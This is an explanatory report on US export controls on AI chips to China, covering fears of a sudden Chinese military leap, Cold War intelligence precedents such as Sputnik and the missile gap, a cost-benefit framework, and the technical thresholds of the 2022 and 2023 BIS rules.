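# Restricting Chinese AI: the US policy debate and the fear of a sudden Chinese military leap

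## What restricting Chinese AI means, and what Washington fears

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell China the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips and the most advanced chipmaking machines. The purpose is largely to keep American technology from strengthening the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. Two administrations have since tightened some of the limits and loosened others, and Congress, the chip industry and the AI companies still disagree about how far the limits should go. One worry behind the dispute is that China will suddenly field an AI-based military capability that US intelligence did not expect, or did not expect so soon. Strategists call this a technological surprise.

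### Why chips

An AI model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. To train a model, its developer starts with weights that do nothing useful and has computers adjust them over weeks or months while processing enormous amounts of text, code and images. The most capable general-purpose models at a given time are called frontier models. To build one, a company needs data, researchers, electricity, money and a great deal of compute, the processing power that specialised chips supply. It also needs compute to run the model for users.

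Most of these inputs are hard for a foreign government to withhold. Text and published research are easy to copy. China also has the researchers. Up to half of the researchers at leading AI conferences in 2022 were Chinese, according to *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), a Brookings Institution researcher's testimony to a House committee. Electricity is, if anything, a Chinese advantage. By Chan's figures, China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, while American developers warn of an energy bottleneck.

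Chips are different because so few companies can make them. They perform huge numbers of calculations at once, contain billions of transistors and depend on a special kind of fast memory that is itself scarce, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The key companies are in a few places, nearly all friendly to the United States. Nvidia and AMD design the leading chips in America, TSMC manufactures most of them in Taiwan, and South Korean firms make most of the memory. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light to print the finest circuit patterns, and American and Japanese firms supply much of the remaining equipment. Chips are also physical goods, so customs officers can at least in principle stop shipments.

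China also makes its own AI chips, and domestic makers, led by Huawei, took nearly 41% of the Chinese market in 2025, according to industry figures that Chan cites. But the US and its allies have kept EUV machines out of China, so Chinese chip factories must print each fine layer in several passes on older equipment, which spoils more chips and raises the cost of the ones that work. Money is a separate constraint that gets less attention. Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, plans to spend about $53 billion on AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned $650 billion for 2026 alone. Some of China's compute shortage would probably remain even if the US lifted all its controls.

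### Licences, the Entity List and open weights

An export control is a legal rule that forbids sending a good, software or technology to certain countries or buyers, or requires the seller to first get government permission, called a licence. In the United States, Congress supplies the legal authority, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. BIS can refuse licence applications by default or weigh each one individually. In January 2026 it adopted case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips, which are powerful but not the best available, as ABC News reports. Sellers still needed a licence but had a better chance of getting one.

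Unlike the main chip rules, which apply to a whole country, the Entity List applies to named organisations. An American company needs a licence to send them goods, software or technology, and BIS usually refuses. Officials from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, vote on additions, according to a Reuters report carried in Chinese by Sputnik as *美国暂缓将DeepSeek及百余家公司列入贸易黑名单* (2026). The panel approved listing the Chinese AI startup DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June. By then, the government had added no organisations to the list since October 2025, the longest gap in over a decade.

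A developer releases a model with open weights when it publishes the numbers set during training, so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. Nobody can recall the file once thousands of people have copied it. Many of the best Chinese models are open in this sense. Most of the best American models are closed, meaning the developer keeps the file and customers use the model over a network, through an account that the company can shut.

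### Four policies under one name

"Restricting Chinese AI" can mean at least four things, and politicians often move between them without notice.

The oldest restriction is **denying chips and chipmaking tools**. BIS sets technical thresholds, mostly for speed, above which a chip needs a licence. In November 2026 it also moved to restrict remote access, which means using chips in another country over a network instead of importing them. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes a rule aimed at sales to third-party data centres.

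**Denying access to American models** is a newer idea, aimed mainly at distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger model. Chan told Congress that American labs had traced large distillation campaigns to Chinese competitors, which used scattered networks of accounts to hide their origin. So far, the companies mostly restrict access themselves. In October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced several barriers, including one that stops users from altering a conversation's history to draw out the model's reasoning. At that time the federal executive branch had issued no comprehensive policy on distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

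**Banning Chinese models in the United States** would restrict American users but would not take any model away from the PLA. The concerns behind a ban are dependence on Chinese models and hidden security flaws. Airbnb already runs its customer service agent on Alibaba's Qwen model, and a US government website has used an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations. Washington has not imposed a general ban. Officials spent part of the summer weighing procurement limits and security warnings instead, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). By November they were discussing a milder plan to make American companies disclose which Chinese models they use, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).

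The last option is **sanctioning Chinese developers**. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July 2026 that the administration could sanction Chinese AI companies that steal intellectual property through distillation. The Pentagon calls Alibaba and Baidu "Chinese military companies". Both reject the label, which could lead to harsher measures, according to Liu (2026), in *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms*. Yet by late November US officials had stopped short of punitive action in the dispute over Chinese models, AsiaOne noted. The experience of Zhipu, a leading developer already on the Entity List, suggests a limit to sanctions. The list restricts what Americans may send to Zhipu, but anyone, including Americans, can still download what it publishes.

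Evidence for one of these policies can be irrelevant to another. For example, Airbnb's reliance on Qwen is relevant to a ban or a disclosure rule, but has little to do with whether Nvidia should sell chips in Shanghai.

### Three fears

The fears behind the policies also run together.

One is *steady catch-up*, in which Chinese models get closer to American ones until the lead no longer gives the United States any military or economic advantage. Experts once put the gap at three years or more, then at months, and in July 2026 apparently at weeks, although estimates vary a good deal with the method (Chow 2026, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*). Everyone can see this happening, so the danger is that Washington responds too slowly. The precedents that Congress cites are mostly slow responses to known threats. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee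 (2026) and the House select committee on China compares Chinese AI models to Huawei's telecoms equipment and DJI's drones, and the chairmen write that "in each case, the warning came early." Another House committee had warned about Huawei in 2012, and Congress later had to pay for a $5 billion programme to remove and replace such equipment.

In a *sudden leap in the open*, by contrast, a Chinese company publishes a model far better than outsiders expected, and officials learn of it on the same day as everyone else. Chow reports that the models Moonshot AI and Alibaba released in July 2026 surprised many in Washington. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer found in September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had kept from general release five months earlier.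 Once such a model is public, American engineers can test it and start on defences immediately, but attackers can start using it just as soon.

The *hidden leap* is the fear closest to technological surprise in the military sense. In this scenario, a Chinese company, laboratory or military unit secretly builds an AI system, and the United States finds out late, perhaps only when the PLA uses it. The system could be a frontier model or a narrower one for steering drones or finding submarines. Public tests of published models reveal little about this risk because they don't cover secret systems.

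Many Chinese developers currently publish their models' weights and detailed technical reports, which makes advances harder to hide. But Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models, according to the House report. If it did, the best published Chinese model might no longer be a good guide to the best one that exists. US intelligence already looks beyond what Chinese companies publish. *China ‘gravely concerned’ by report of CIA intelligence for US AI labs* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Washington Post report that a new CIA unit briefs American AI labs on where Chinese work is advancing and where it is struggling. Still, the fear of a hidden leap in AI rests more on what is possible than on any publicly known case.

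Slowing China's access to chips might help against all three, but not equally. It could prolong a steady race by years but do nothing about a military system that needs only a modest number of chips.

### Who wants what

Leaders of both parties in Congress want tighter controls, so that China gets fewer chips and tools. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said the door must be "slammed shut" on advanced chips going to China, and the senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, criticized the sales as a danger to national security (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House select committee on China, praised the November rule on remote access (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Secretary of State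 Marco Rubio has backed controls on chipmaking equipment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes selling China either powerful chips or the equipment to make them (EconoTimes, *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*, 2026). Anthropic also competes with Chinese developers for customers.

Some argue that the US should sell China controlled amounts of chips, so that it stays dependent on American technology. The best-known advocate is Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who has an obvious financial interest. Some members of the Trump administration agree with him, as ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reports. The administration approved H200 sales for this reason. In November 2026, in the days between Huang's resignation and reinstatement, Nvidia said it was no longer shipping the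 H200 to China.

Chan wants to keep the existing controls but put most of the effort into American innovation and adoption, including more electricity, stronger American open-weight models and more compute for universities. Industry groups whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google share part of this position. They are lobbying against new chip bills, which they say would stifle innovation, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

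One option is to seek agreements with Beijing, and Presidents Trump and Xi have taken some steps. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The leaders then agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The reports describe cooperation on safety and incidents but mention no limit on what either military may build.

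These positions are compatible, and the Trump administration has acted on several at once. It issued the remote-access rule three days before the Shenzhen meeting, but had been holding back more than 100 approved Entity List additions for months to avoid angering Beijing. Chan supports both existing controls and safety talks.

### The questions underneath

Much of the disagreement comes down to matters of fact, and events since 2021 bear on them.

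- When China tested a hypersonic weapon in 2021, what exactly surprised US officials: that the weapon existed, or how soon it came?
- What did the controls of October 2022 stop, and what did they leave open?
- Does the PLA need frontier models, or does it mostly buy cheaper and more ordinary systems?
- DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 despite the controls. Did the controls fail, or even push Chinese companies to become more efficient?
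- Do sales of Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips make China dependent, or do they just give it more compute?
- Claude Mythos Preview prompted a proposal to secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. Could policy deliver that, and what would the United States do with the time?
- How far behind was China when Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and how much does the answer depend on who measures?
- Can any chip control hold if companies such as Singapore-based Megaspeed, a large buyer of Nvidia chips, offer a route around it?
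- And if a Chinese laboratory did make a leap in secret, what would US intelligence be able to see beforehand?

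## China's 2021 hypersonic test and the record of technological surprise

On 27 July 2021 China launched a rocket that carried an unpowered glider into low orbit. The glider flew around the world, re-entered the atmosphere and came down inside China. Such hypersonic vehicles travel at more than five times the speed of sound and can steer on the way down. This one covered about 40,000 kilometres in more than 100 minutes, according to a Pentagon report on China's military quoted in The War Zone's *More Details On China's Exotic Orbital Hypersonic Weapon Come To Light*.

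The flight became public on 16 October, when the Financial Times reported that China had sent a nuclear-capable missile around the earth and that its progress had surprised US intelligence officials (The Times of Israel, *China secretly tests earth-circling, nuclear-capable hypersonic missile*). Two days later, Beijing said it had tested a spacecraft, not a missile (DW, *China denies hypersonic missile launch*, 2021).

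The glider missed its target by about two dozen miles. Asked whether it had hit, General John Hyten, then the second-ranking officer in the US military, said "Close enough" (CBS News, *No. 2 in U.S. military reveals new details about China's hypersonic weapons*). An ordinary intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) follows a predictable arc that long-range radar can track. A glider flies lower and manoeuvres, so it is harder to find with radar. A weapon that passes through orbit can also approach the United States from the south, over Antarctica, while most American early-warning radar covers the Arctic. Hyten thought it looked like a "first-use weapon", suited to a surprise nuclear attack.

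### What was unexpected in 2021

The system China tested in 2021 combined two existing technologies, orbital bombardment and a hypersonic glider. The Soviet Union developed an orbital bombardment system in the 1960s and deployed it in the 1970s, according to *China Tested Hypersonic Capability, U.S. Says* (Bugos, 2021). China's gliders were also publicly known. *China's Advanced Weapons* (Acton, 2017), a piece of testimony, covered what outsiders could learn from their flight tests, and China paraded a shorter-range missile with a glider in 2019. The combination was new, and the test may have included another novelty. In November it emerged that the glider had reportedly fired a projectile in hypersonic flight, which no country had done before, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Some experts thought the projectile was an air-to-air missile and others thought it was a countermeasure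 against missile defences, according to The Standard's *China fires hypersonic missile only country to possess such technology*.

So the surprise seems to have been mostly about how far China had got, and how soon. Even that is hard to establish, because most of the statements that suggest foresight came after the launch, so they don't show what American analysts expected in June. Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall spoke of possible Chinese "strikes from space" in September 2021, two months after the flight, and later said he had only meant that they were feasible. Admiral Charles Richard, who commanded US nuclear forces, said on 18 October that he was "not surprised at reports like this", but he had presumably seen the classified evidence by then.

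General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said on 27 October that the test was "very close" to a "Sputnik moment", as Axios' *Top general* (2021) reported. A week later he qualified the comparison, saying that Sputnik had been new in 1957, whereas the United States had been working on hypersonic weapons for years (Bertuca 2021, in *Milley says China's 'very significant' hypersonic test creates 'strategic instability'*). The comparison stuck, and commentators later also called DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 Sputnik moments.

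Few if any US policies appear to have changed because of the test. The State Department said it had contacted Beijing about reducing nuclear risk, and Milley called for more communication with China's government and military. American hypersonic programmes were already under way, though Hyten said the United States had run nine tests in five years while China had run hundreds. He told CBS News that the July test had not created the sense of urgency that Sputnik did, though he thought it should have. The chip controls came a year after the disclosure, but that timing alone is not evidence that the disclosure led to them.

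### Sputnik: a forecast that did not help

The Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit on 4 October 1957. The launch stunned the American public, but the US government had expected a Soviet satellite for years, as Ryan and Keeley show from declassified records in *Sputnik and US Intelligence*. In a National Intelligence Estimate of December 1955, the US intelligence agencies jointly judged that the Soviets could orbit a simple satellite by 1958. In another, in March 1957, they judged that the Soviets could do it that year and would probably make a major effort to be first.

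The estimates gave no launch date. Ryan and Keeley distinguish strategic warning, which is knowing that something is likely within some period, from tactical warning, which is knowing when. The CIA had a little tactical warning. In July 1957 a Soviet scientist told a colleague that the launch would come in September or October. But a CIA report on 30 September, based on remarks at a conference in Washington, gave the impression that nothing was imminent, and the Soviet Union launched Sputnik on the last day of that conference.

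In 1955 the Eisenhower administration chose a Navy satellite design that could not fly before 1958 over an Army proposal that might have been ready a year earlier. Eisenhower wanted to keep the satellite scientific and avoid slowing the military's missile work. His advisers had warned him that the first country into orbit would gain prestige, but he didn't think that mattered much. He did not foresee how Americans would react to the Soviets getting there first, and he could not have learned this from any intelligence estimate of Soviet rocketry.

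There are reasons to discount this account a little. Ryan and Keeley were writing in the CIA's own journal, and the historian Vince Houghton said in Code and Dagger's *CIA to Release New Sputnik Documents* (2017) that such documents sometimes exist to protect the agency's reputation. The introduction to David (2020), in *Starting to Crack a Hard Target*, goes further and says that the United States had missed practically every important Soviet breakthrough of the period, including Sputnik and the first ICBM tests. The dated estimates about the satellite seem to me too specific to dismiss as hindsight, but the criticism is fair for the missile, which was the development with real military importance. When Moscow announced in August 1957 that it had successfully tested an ICBM, the CIA's deputy director could neither confirm nor deny it to Congress.

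Milley's distinction also looks weaker against this record, because the two cases differ mainly in how the public reacted. By 1957 the United States had been building a satellite for two years, much as it had been working on hypersonic weapons before 2021.

### The missile gap: a lead that did not exist

After Sputnik, American analysts made the opposite mistake. They believed the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of ICBMs, while the United States planned to have 24 Atlas missiles ready by 1960 and 65 by 1961. Politicians called the predicted difference the "missile gap".

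The figures below come from a 1968 talking paper in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970); Fred Kaplan's chapter in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, edited by Bird and Bird; and two intelligence estimates printed by the State Department, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) and *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963).

| Estimate made in | Period it refers to | Soviet ICBM strength |
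|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | mid-1960 to mid-1961 | possibly 500 missiles |
| February 1960 | mid-1961 | 140–200 launchers |
| February 1960 (Army and Navy dissent) | mid-1961 | 50 missiles |
| September 1961 | September 1961 | 10–25 launchers |
| September 1961 (Air Force dissent) | mid-1961 | about 50 launchers |
| October 1963 | whole deployment of the first-generation ICBM | 4 launchers at one site |

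The last row leaves out launchers at the Soviet test range, but Day's *Of myths and missiles* also gives four as the true number of deployed missiles. The February 1960 forecast was 35 to 50 times that number.

American analysts were right about the missile itself but wrong about how many the Soviets would build. Soviet test flights showed that it was powerful and reliable. But it was also too cumbersome to deploy in quantity, and around 1958 Soviet leaders apparently decided to build only a few while they worked on a better one. American analysts could watch the tests but had almost no view of factories or launch sites, and Soviet Premier Nikita Khrushchev was boasting of mass production. According to the CIA's talking paper, analysts would have preferred to give no numbers at all, but defence planners needed them.

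Money and rivalry pushed up the estimates of Soviet missiles. A large Soviet missile force justified a large American one, which the Air Force would operate, and Air Force intelligence kept producing the high estimates. Kaplan argues that the original figure of 500 came from an earlier Air Force prediction of about 500 Soviet long-range bombers. When the bombers failed to appear, analysts "essentially changed" the word "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the number.

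The same count of Soviet missile tests could support two different conclusions. By August 1958 the CIA had counted only six Soviet ICBM tests. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the Atlas, thought a missile needed at least 20 tests before it was ready for service. He thought six tests were too few for the forecast of hundreds of missiles to be right, so he concluded that the CIA must be missing tests. Over the following months the CIA instead came to believe that the forecast was too high, but it was slow to abandon the forecast because it had no better number.

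It faced a problem that Kaplan calls negative evidence, which is how long to look for something before deciding it isn't there. An intelligence working group reported in April 1960 that the test range was the only operational Soviet ICBM site, according to a history released by the Defense Department. The official estimate stayed substantially the same through that year's presidential election. Spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, so there could still be missiles in the rest. Corona, the first American photographic satellite programme, settled the matter. Its first fully successful satellite, in August 1960, returned more usable pictures than all 24 U-2 flights over Soviet territory. A Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, also reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. By September 1961 the estimate had fallen sharply, to 10–25 launchers.

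By then the United States was ahead. Bird and Bird write that after the Soviet successes of 1957, the country had started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. It would surely have wanted some of them anyway, so the false alarm wasn't responsible for all of the spending.

### Two errors, and three things to be wrong about

A government that fears a rival's sudden leap can miss a real one or act on one that isn't coming. Without better evidence, guarding against either error makes the other more likely. An analyst who treats every unphotographed forest as a possible missile base will rarely miss a real base, but will often suspect one where there is none. Better evidence can reduce both errors, as photographs from the US Corona satellites did.

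Each error also makes the other more likely. An agency that has just been blamed for missing a leap has little reason to play down the next one. After Sputnik, one congressman accused the CIA of being "asleep at the switch", although its forecast had been about right. The highest missile estimate followed within weeks, and the CIA's own talking paper lists Sputnik among the influences on that estimate.

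It also matters whether a state is wrong about whether a technology works, about its timing, or about its use, meaning how many the rival will build and what for. In 1957 American officials were right about the satellite's technology and roughly right about its timing. In 1960 they understood the missile's technology but badly misjudged its use. In 2021 the main surprise seems to have been timing, and use is still in dispute. Hyten thought the weapon was meant for a first strike, while Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment thought China was responding to a possible breakthrough in American missile defence.

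A strong Chinese AI model proves that Chinese developers can build it, but not that the PLA has put it into a weapon or ever will.

### When restriction pays

The choice to restrict a rival's technology can be put as a simple inequality. Restriction pays when

p × r × L > C

Here p is the chance that the rival makes a harmful leap in a given period, L is the loss from such a leap without any restriction, r is the share of that loss that restriction would prevent, and C is the loss from restricting, including lost sales, retaliation and worse relations.

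Suppose, purely for illustration, that over ten years p is 5%, r is 20%, L is $2 trillion and C is $15 billion. The expected benefit of restriction is 0.05 × 0.2 × $2 trillion, or $20 billion, which exceeds the cost. With the other numbers unchanged, the benefit drops below the cost once p falls below 3.75%. Nobody can measure the chance of a secret breakthrough that precisely. Even the missile estimates, which concerned a physical object that analysts had watched in flight, were off by a factor of 35 or more.

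People who argue about p often neglect r, which can matter just as much. If the feared weapon needs few advanced chips, a chip control may prevent only 2% of the harm. In the example, the benefit would be $2 billion, so the restriction would not be worth its cost even if everyone agreed that the danger is real.

A deeper flaw in the inequality is that it treats p as fixed whatever the United States does. Restriction might lower p by leaving the rival short of equipment, but it might also raise p by giving the rival a reason to look for another route. If Panda is right, the 2021 test illustrates the second effect, because American work on missile defence helped prompt a weapon designed to get around it. Panda was inferring Chinese motives from outside, and missile defence is not an export control, but either could plausibly lead a rival to look for a way around it.

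A better version compares the expected loss in the two worlds. Write p₀ and L₀ for the chance and the loss without restriction, and p₁ and L₁ for the same quantities with it, before subtracting the share r that restriction prevents. Restriction pays when

p₀ × L₀ − p₁ × (1 − r) × L₁ > C

If restriction changes neither the chance nor the loss, this reduces to the first formula. If it raises the chance of a leap from 5% to 6%, the benefit in the example drops from $20 billion to $4 billion, well below the cost. If it lowers the chance to 4%, the benefit rises to $36 billion, so a change of one percentage point in either direction matters more than most of what the two sides argue about.

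Restriction may also raise L by making the rival harder to watch. Much of the CIA's warning about Sputnik came from Soviet scientists talking at conferences and to the press, and Chinese AI companies' published models and papers are now a similar source of information. A rival that expects its disclosures to bring new restrictions has a reason to stop making them. The United States would then have less time to prepare for a leap, so the same leap would do more damage. In the example, a 10% rise in L, with p still at 5%, cuts the benefit to $12 billion, again less than the cost. Secrecy would also leave analysts with less evidence for estimating p the next time, roughly the position they were in before Corona.

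## The October 2022 chip controls

On 7 October 2022 BIS published the first American limits on AI chips that applied to the whole of China. Until then it had mostly restricted individual companies, adding Huawei to the Entity List in 2019 and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, in 2020. In August 2022 it had written to Nvidia and AMD to require licences for their best AI chips. The October rule covered every buyer in China, civilian or military, and applied to chipmaking machines as well as chips. *United States Creates New Export Controls on China* (2022), a client note from the law firm Gibson Dunn, called the result "an effective embargo" on the means of making certain advanced chips and supercomputers.

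### The military case

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave its reasons in the text of the rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It wrote that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to speed up military planning and logistics, to run autonomous systems for jamming and radar, and to design nuclear weapons and missiles. Its most specific evidence concerned two supercomputers, Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, which China's National University of Defense Technology had built with American processors and which BIS believed were used for nuclear weapons work. In April 2021 BIS had also listed seven Chinese organisations, saying that computing facilities like theirs helped to design hypersonic missiles. That was three months before the glider flight, so American concern about the computers used to develop such weapons predated it.

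BIS justified restricting all of China, not just its army, by citing military-civil fusion, Beijing's policy of removing barriers between civilian research and the defence industry. Many older controls applied only if a seller knew that a product would serve a forbidden purpose, and fusion makes that hard to know. This is a good argument about enforcement, but without the technical thresholds to limit it, it would justify withholding almost any useful product from almost any Chinese buyer.

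AI played a smaller part in the case for the 2022 rule than one might expect. The rule came out nearly eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. When the Bureau of Industry and Security revised the rule a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it put much more weight on frontier models, which it said could help with target recognition, missile guidance and cyberattacks. These claims are mostly about what the technology makes possible, and they don't establish how much of it the PLA uses.

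### "As large of a lead as possible"

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, made the strategic case three weeks before the rule. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he said the United States had followed a "sliding scale", trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors, so it could stop restricting older products as the technology improved. He said that the strategic environment had changed, and that in "foundational" technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, the country now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible". BIS officials tied their rule to that phrase at a briefing on 13 October, according to Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022).

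Sullivan also drew a lesson from Russia, which he said was putting dishwasher chips into military equipment after invading Ukraine. He concluded that export controls could harm an adversary and even weaken its forces over time. That lesson applies less well to China, which has a large chip industry of its own and wasn't fighting a war that used up its stocks.

The goal of a lead "as large as possible" also has no stopping point. It includes a benefit but leaves out C, the cost of restriction in the inequality above. BIS was more cautious. In 2023 it called its approach "calibrated" and said it had tried not to undercut American technology leadership or interfere unduly with trade. Officials who want the largest possible lead and those who want calibrated controls could both have supported the 2022 rule, but they would disagree about nearly every chip Nvidia later designed for China.

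### How the rule works

Sellers needed a licence to export a chip to China if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and also scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing speed. BIS would normally refuse to grant one. Sellers also needed a licence for a wide range of goods if they knew the goods were going into a Chinese supercomputer, defined as a machine that performs at least 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations a second within 41,600 cubic feet. About 5,100 of Nvidia's A100 chips would reach that speed.

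For **chipmaking tools**, BIS combined a list with a catch-all. The list named machines that deposit very thin films of metal, such as cobalt and tungsten, in the smallest parts of a chip. The catch-all required a licence for any item under American jurisdiction, however ordinary, if the seller knew that it would help make chips at an advanced Chinese factory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) gives the thresholds:

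- logic chips of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or better, with transistors that stand up from the surface instead of lying flat;
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, with a half-pitch (half the spacing of its repeating lines) of 18 nanometres or less;
- NAND flash, used for storage, with 128 layers or more.

BIS would apply a presumption of denial to license applications for Chinese-owned factories and review those for foreign-owned factories case by case. It also restricted items that Chinese firms could use to build their own chipmaking machines.

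The controls covered foreign-made goods through the foreign direct product rule. This rule extends American jurisdiction to a product that never enters the United States, if the maker used certain American software or technology, or made the product in a plant that depends on equipment derived from them. Nearly every advanced chip factory meets one of these conditions. TSMC therefore needs an American licence to deliver a chip above the threshold from Taiwan to a Chinese company. BIS even required a Chinese company to get a licence to send some of its own chip designs out of China, if it had produced them with American software. Another version of the rule covered 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including several national supercomputing centres and the facial-recognition companies SenseTime and Megvii.

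Finally, the rule required **US persons** (American citizens, permanent residents and companies) to get a licence before helping a Chinese factory develop or make advanced chips, even with machines that contained nothing American. This help included arranging shipments and servicing equipment. Within a week, ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China.

BIS brought all the controls into force within two weeks and asked for comments afterwards. It later said that six months' notice would have let Chinese buyers stockpile tools and parts.

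### The arithmetic of TPP

The 2022 rule multiplied a chip's top speed by the length of the numbers it was working with. In 2023 BIS gave the result a name, total processing performance (TPP), and a cleaner definition:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

A multiply-accumulate operation (MAC) multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Neural networks consist largely of such steps. MacTOPS is how many trillion of them a chip can do per second, and the formula multiplies this by 2 because manufacturers count each step as two operations. In practice, the score is therefore the advertised number of operations, in trillions per second, multiplied by the bit length. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts.

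Nvidia's datasheet for the A100 lists 312 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion with 8-bit numbers. Both 312 × 16 and 624 × 8 equal 4,992.

BIS calculates TPP from a chip's speed without skipping any operations, so the advertised speed can be too high to use. Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the H200, which has the same processor as the H100, but that number assumes the chip can skip half the work because many of the values are zero. Without skipping, the H100 performs 1,978.9 trillion, according to specifications collected by the researcher Glenn Lockwood, so its TPP is 15,831. The H20, a later chip for the Chinese market, performs 296 trillion, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores*, so its TPP is 2,368.

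In 2023 BIS added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only the parts with modern, upright transistors. The A100 measures 826 square millimetres and the H100 measures 814. The H20 is an H100 with much of it switched off. The A800 and H800 in the table are versions of the A100 and H100 for China.

| Chip | TPP | Links (GB/s) | Performance density | Under the 2022 rule | Under the 2023 rule |
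|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | restricted | restricted |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | free to sell | restricted |
| H100 | 15,831 | 900 | 19.4 | restricted | restricted |
| H800 | 15,831 | 400 | 19.4 | free to sell | restricted |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | free to sell | free to sell |

BIS evidently set its 2022 thresholds to just cover the A100, which met the link threshold exactly and exceeded the processing threshold of 4,800 by 4%. It then kept the processing threshold at 4,800 while American chips improved. The H100 scores 3.3 times that figure, and Nvidia's B200, announced in 2024, scores about 7.5 times. With a fixed threshold, the lead in chips that Sullivan wanted grows without further tightening, provided that China can't make or smuggle enough good chips.

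The threshold also fits AI better than it fits the nuclear and missile simulations that BIS stressed in 2022. Such simulations generally need 64-bit numbers. The H100 does 66.9 trillion 64-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of 4,282, so even the H100 would fall below the threshold if judged on this work alone.

### Slower links, and the 2023 revision

The 2022 control applied only to chips that met both tests. Nvidia therefore kept the A100's processing speed, cut the speed of its links from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, and sold the result in China as the A800. It made the H800 the same way, cutting the H100's link speed from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second. The H800 was legal to sell in China even though its score was more than three times the threshold.

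Link speed was a reasonable criterion because training a frontier model involves splitting the work across thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and slow links leave the processors waiting. BIS presumably hoped to block large training clusters while allowing exports of fast individual chips. But engineers can arrange the calculations so that chips exchange less data, or exchange it while they compute. DeepSeek did much of this on H800s. By October 2023 BIS had concluded that some uncontrolled chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

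The revision dropped the link test, as Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains. A data-centre chip now needed a licence if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its performance density at least 5.92. Sellers of somewhat weaker data-centre chips could instead notify BIS and wait 25 days for an objection.

BIS added density to stop buyers from using more, smaller chips instead. If Nvidia cut the A100 into two equal halves, each would have a TPP of 2,496, below 4,800. But each would also have half the area, so its density would still be 6.0 and it would still need a licence. To avoid the licence requirement, Nvidia would have to shrink the chip to less than a third of its original size, which would bring its TPP under 1,600, or spread the same performance over a much larger area.

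Nvidia used more silicon in the H20 to keep its performance density low. The notification tier began at a TPP of 2,400, or at 1,600 with a density of 3.2, and the H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9. A chip with that TPP needs at least 740 square millimetres to stay under the density limit, which is nearly the area of an H100, for 15% of the H100's TPP. Since the rules no longer limited the speed of links between chips, Nvidia restored it to 900 gigabytes a second, against 400 on the A800, and gave the H20 faster memory than the H100, as Guru3D's *NVIDIA Introduces New Product Line for China Adhering to US Export Regulations* reports. Fast memory is especially useful for running trained models. Within weeks of BIS closing one gap in the rules, Nvidia had a product that used another. This will probably happen with any published threshold, because a company that loses sales above the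 threshold has a strong incentive to build chips just below it.

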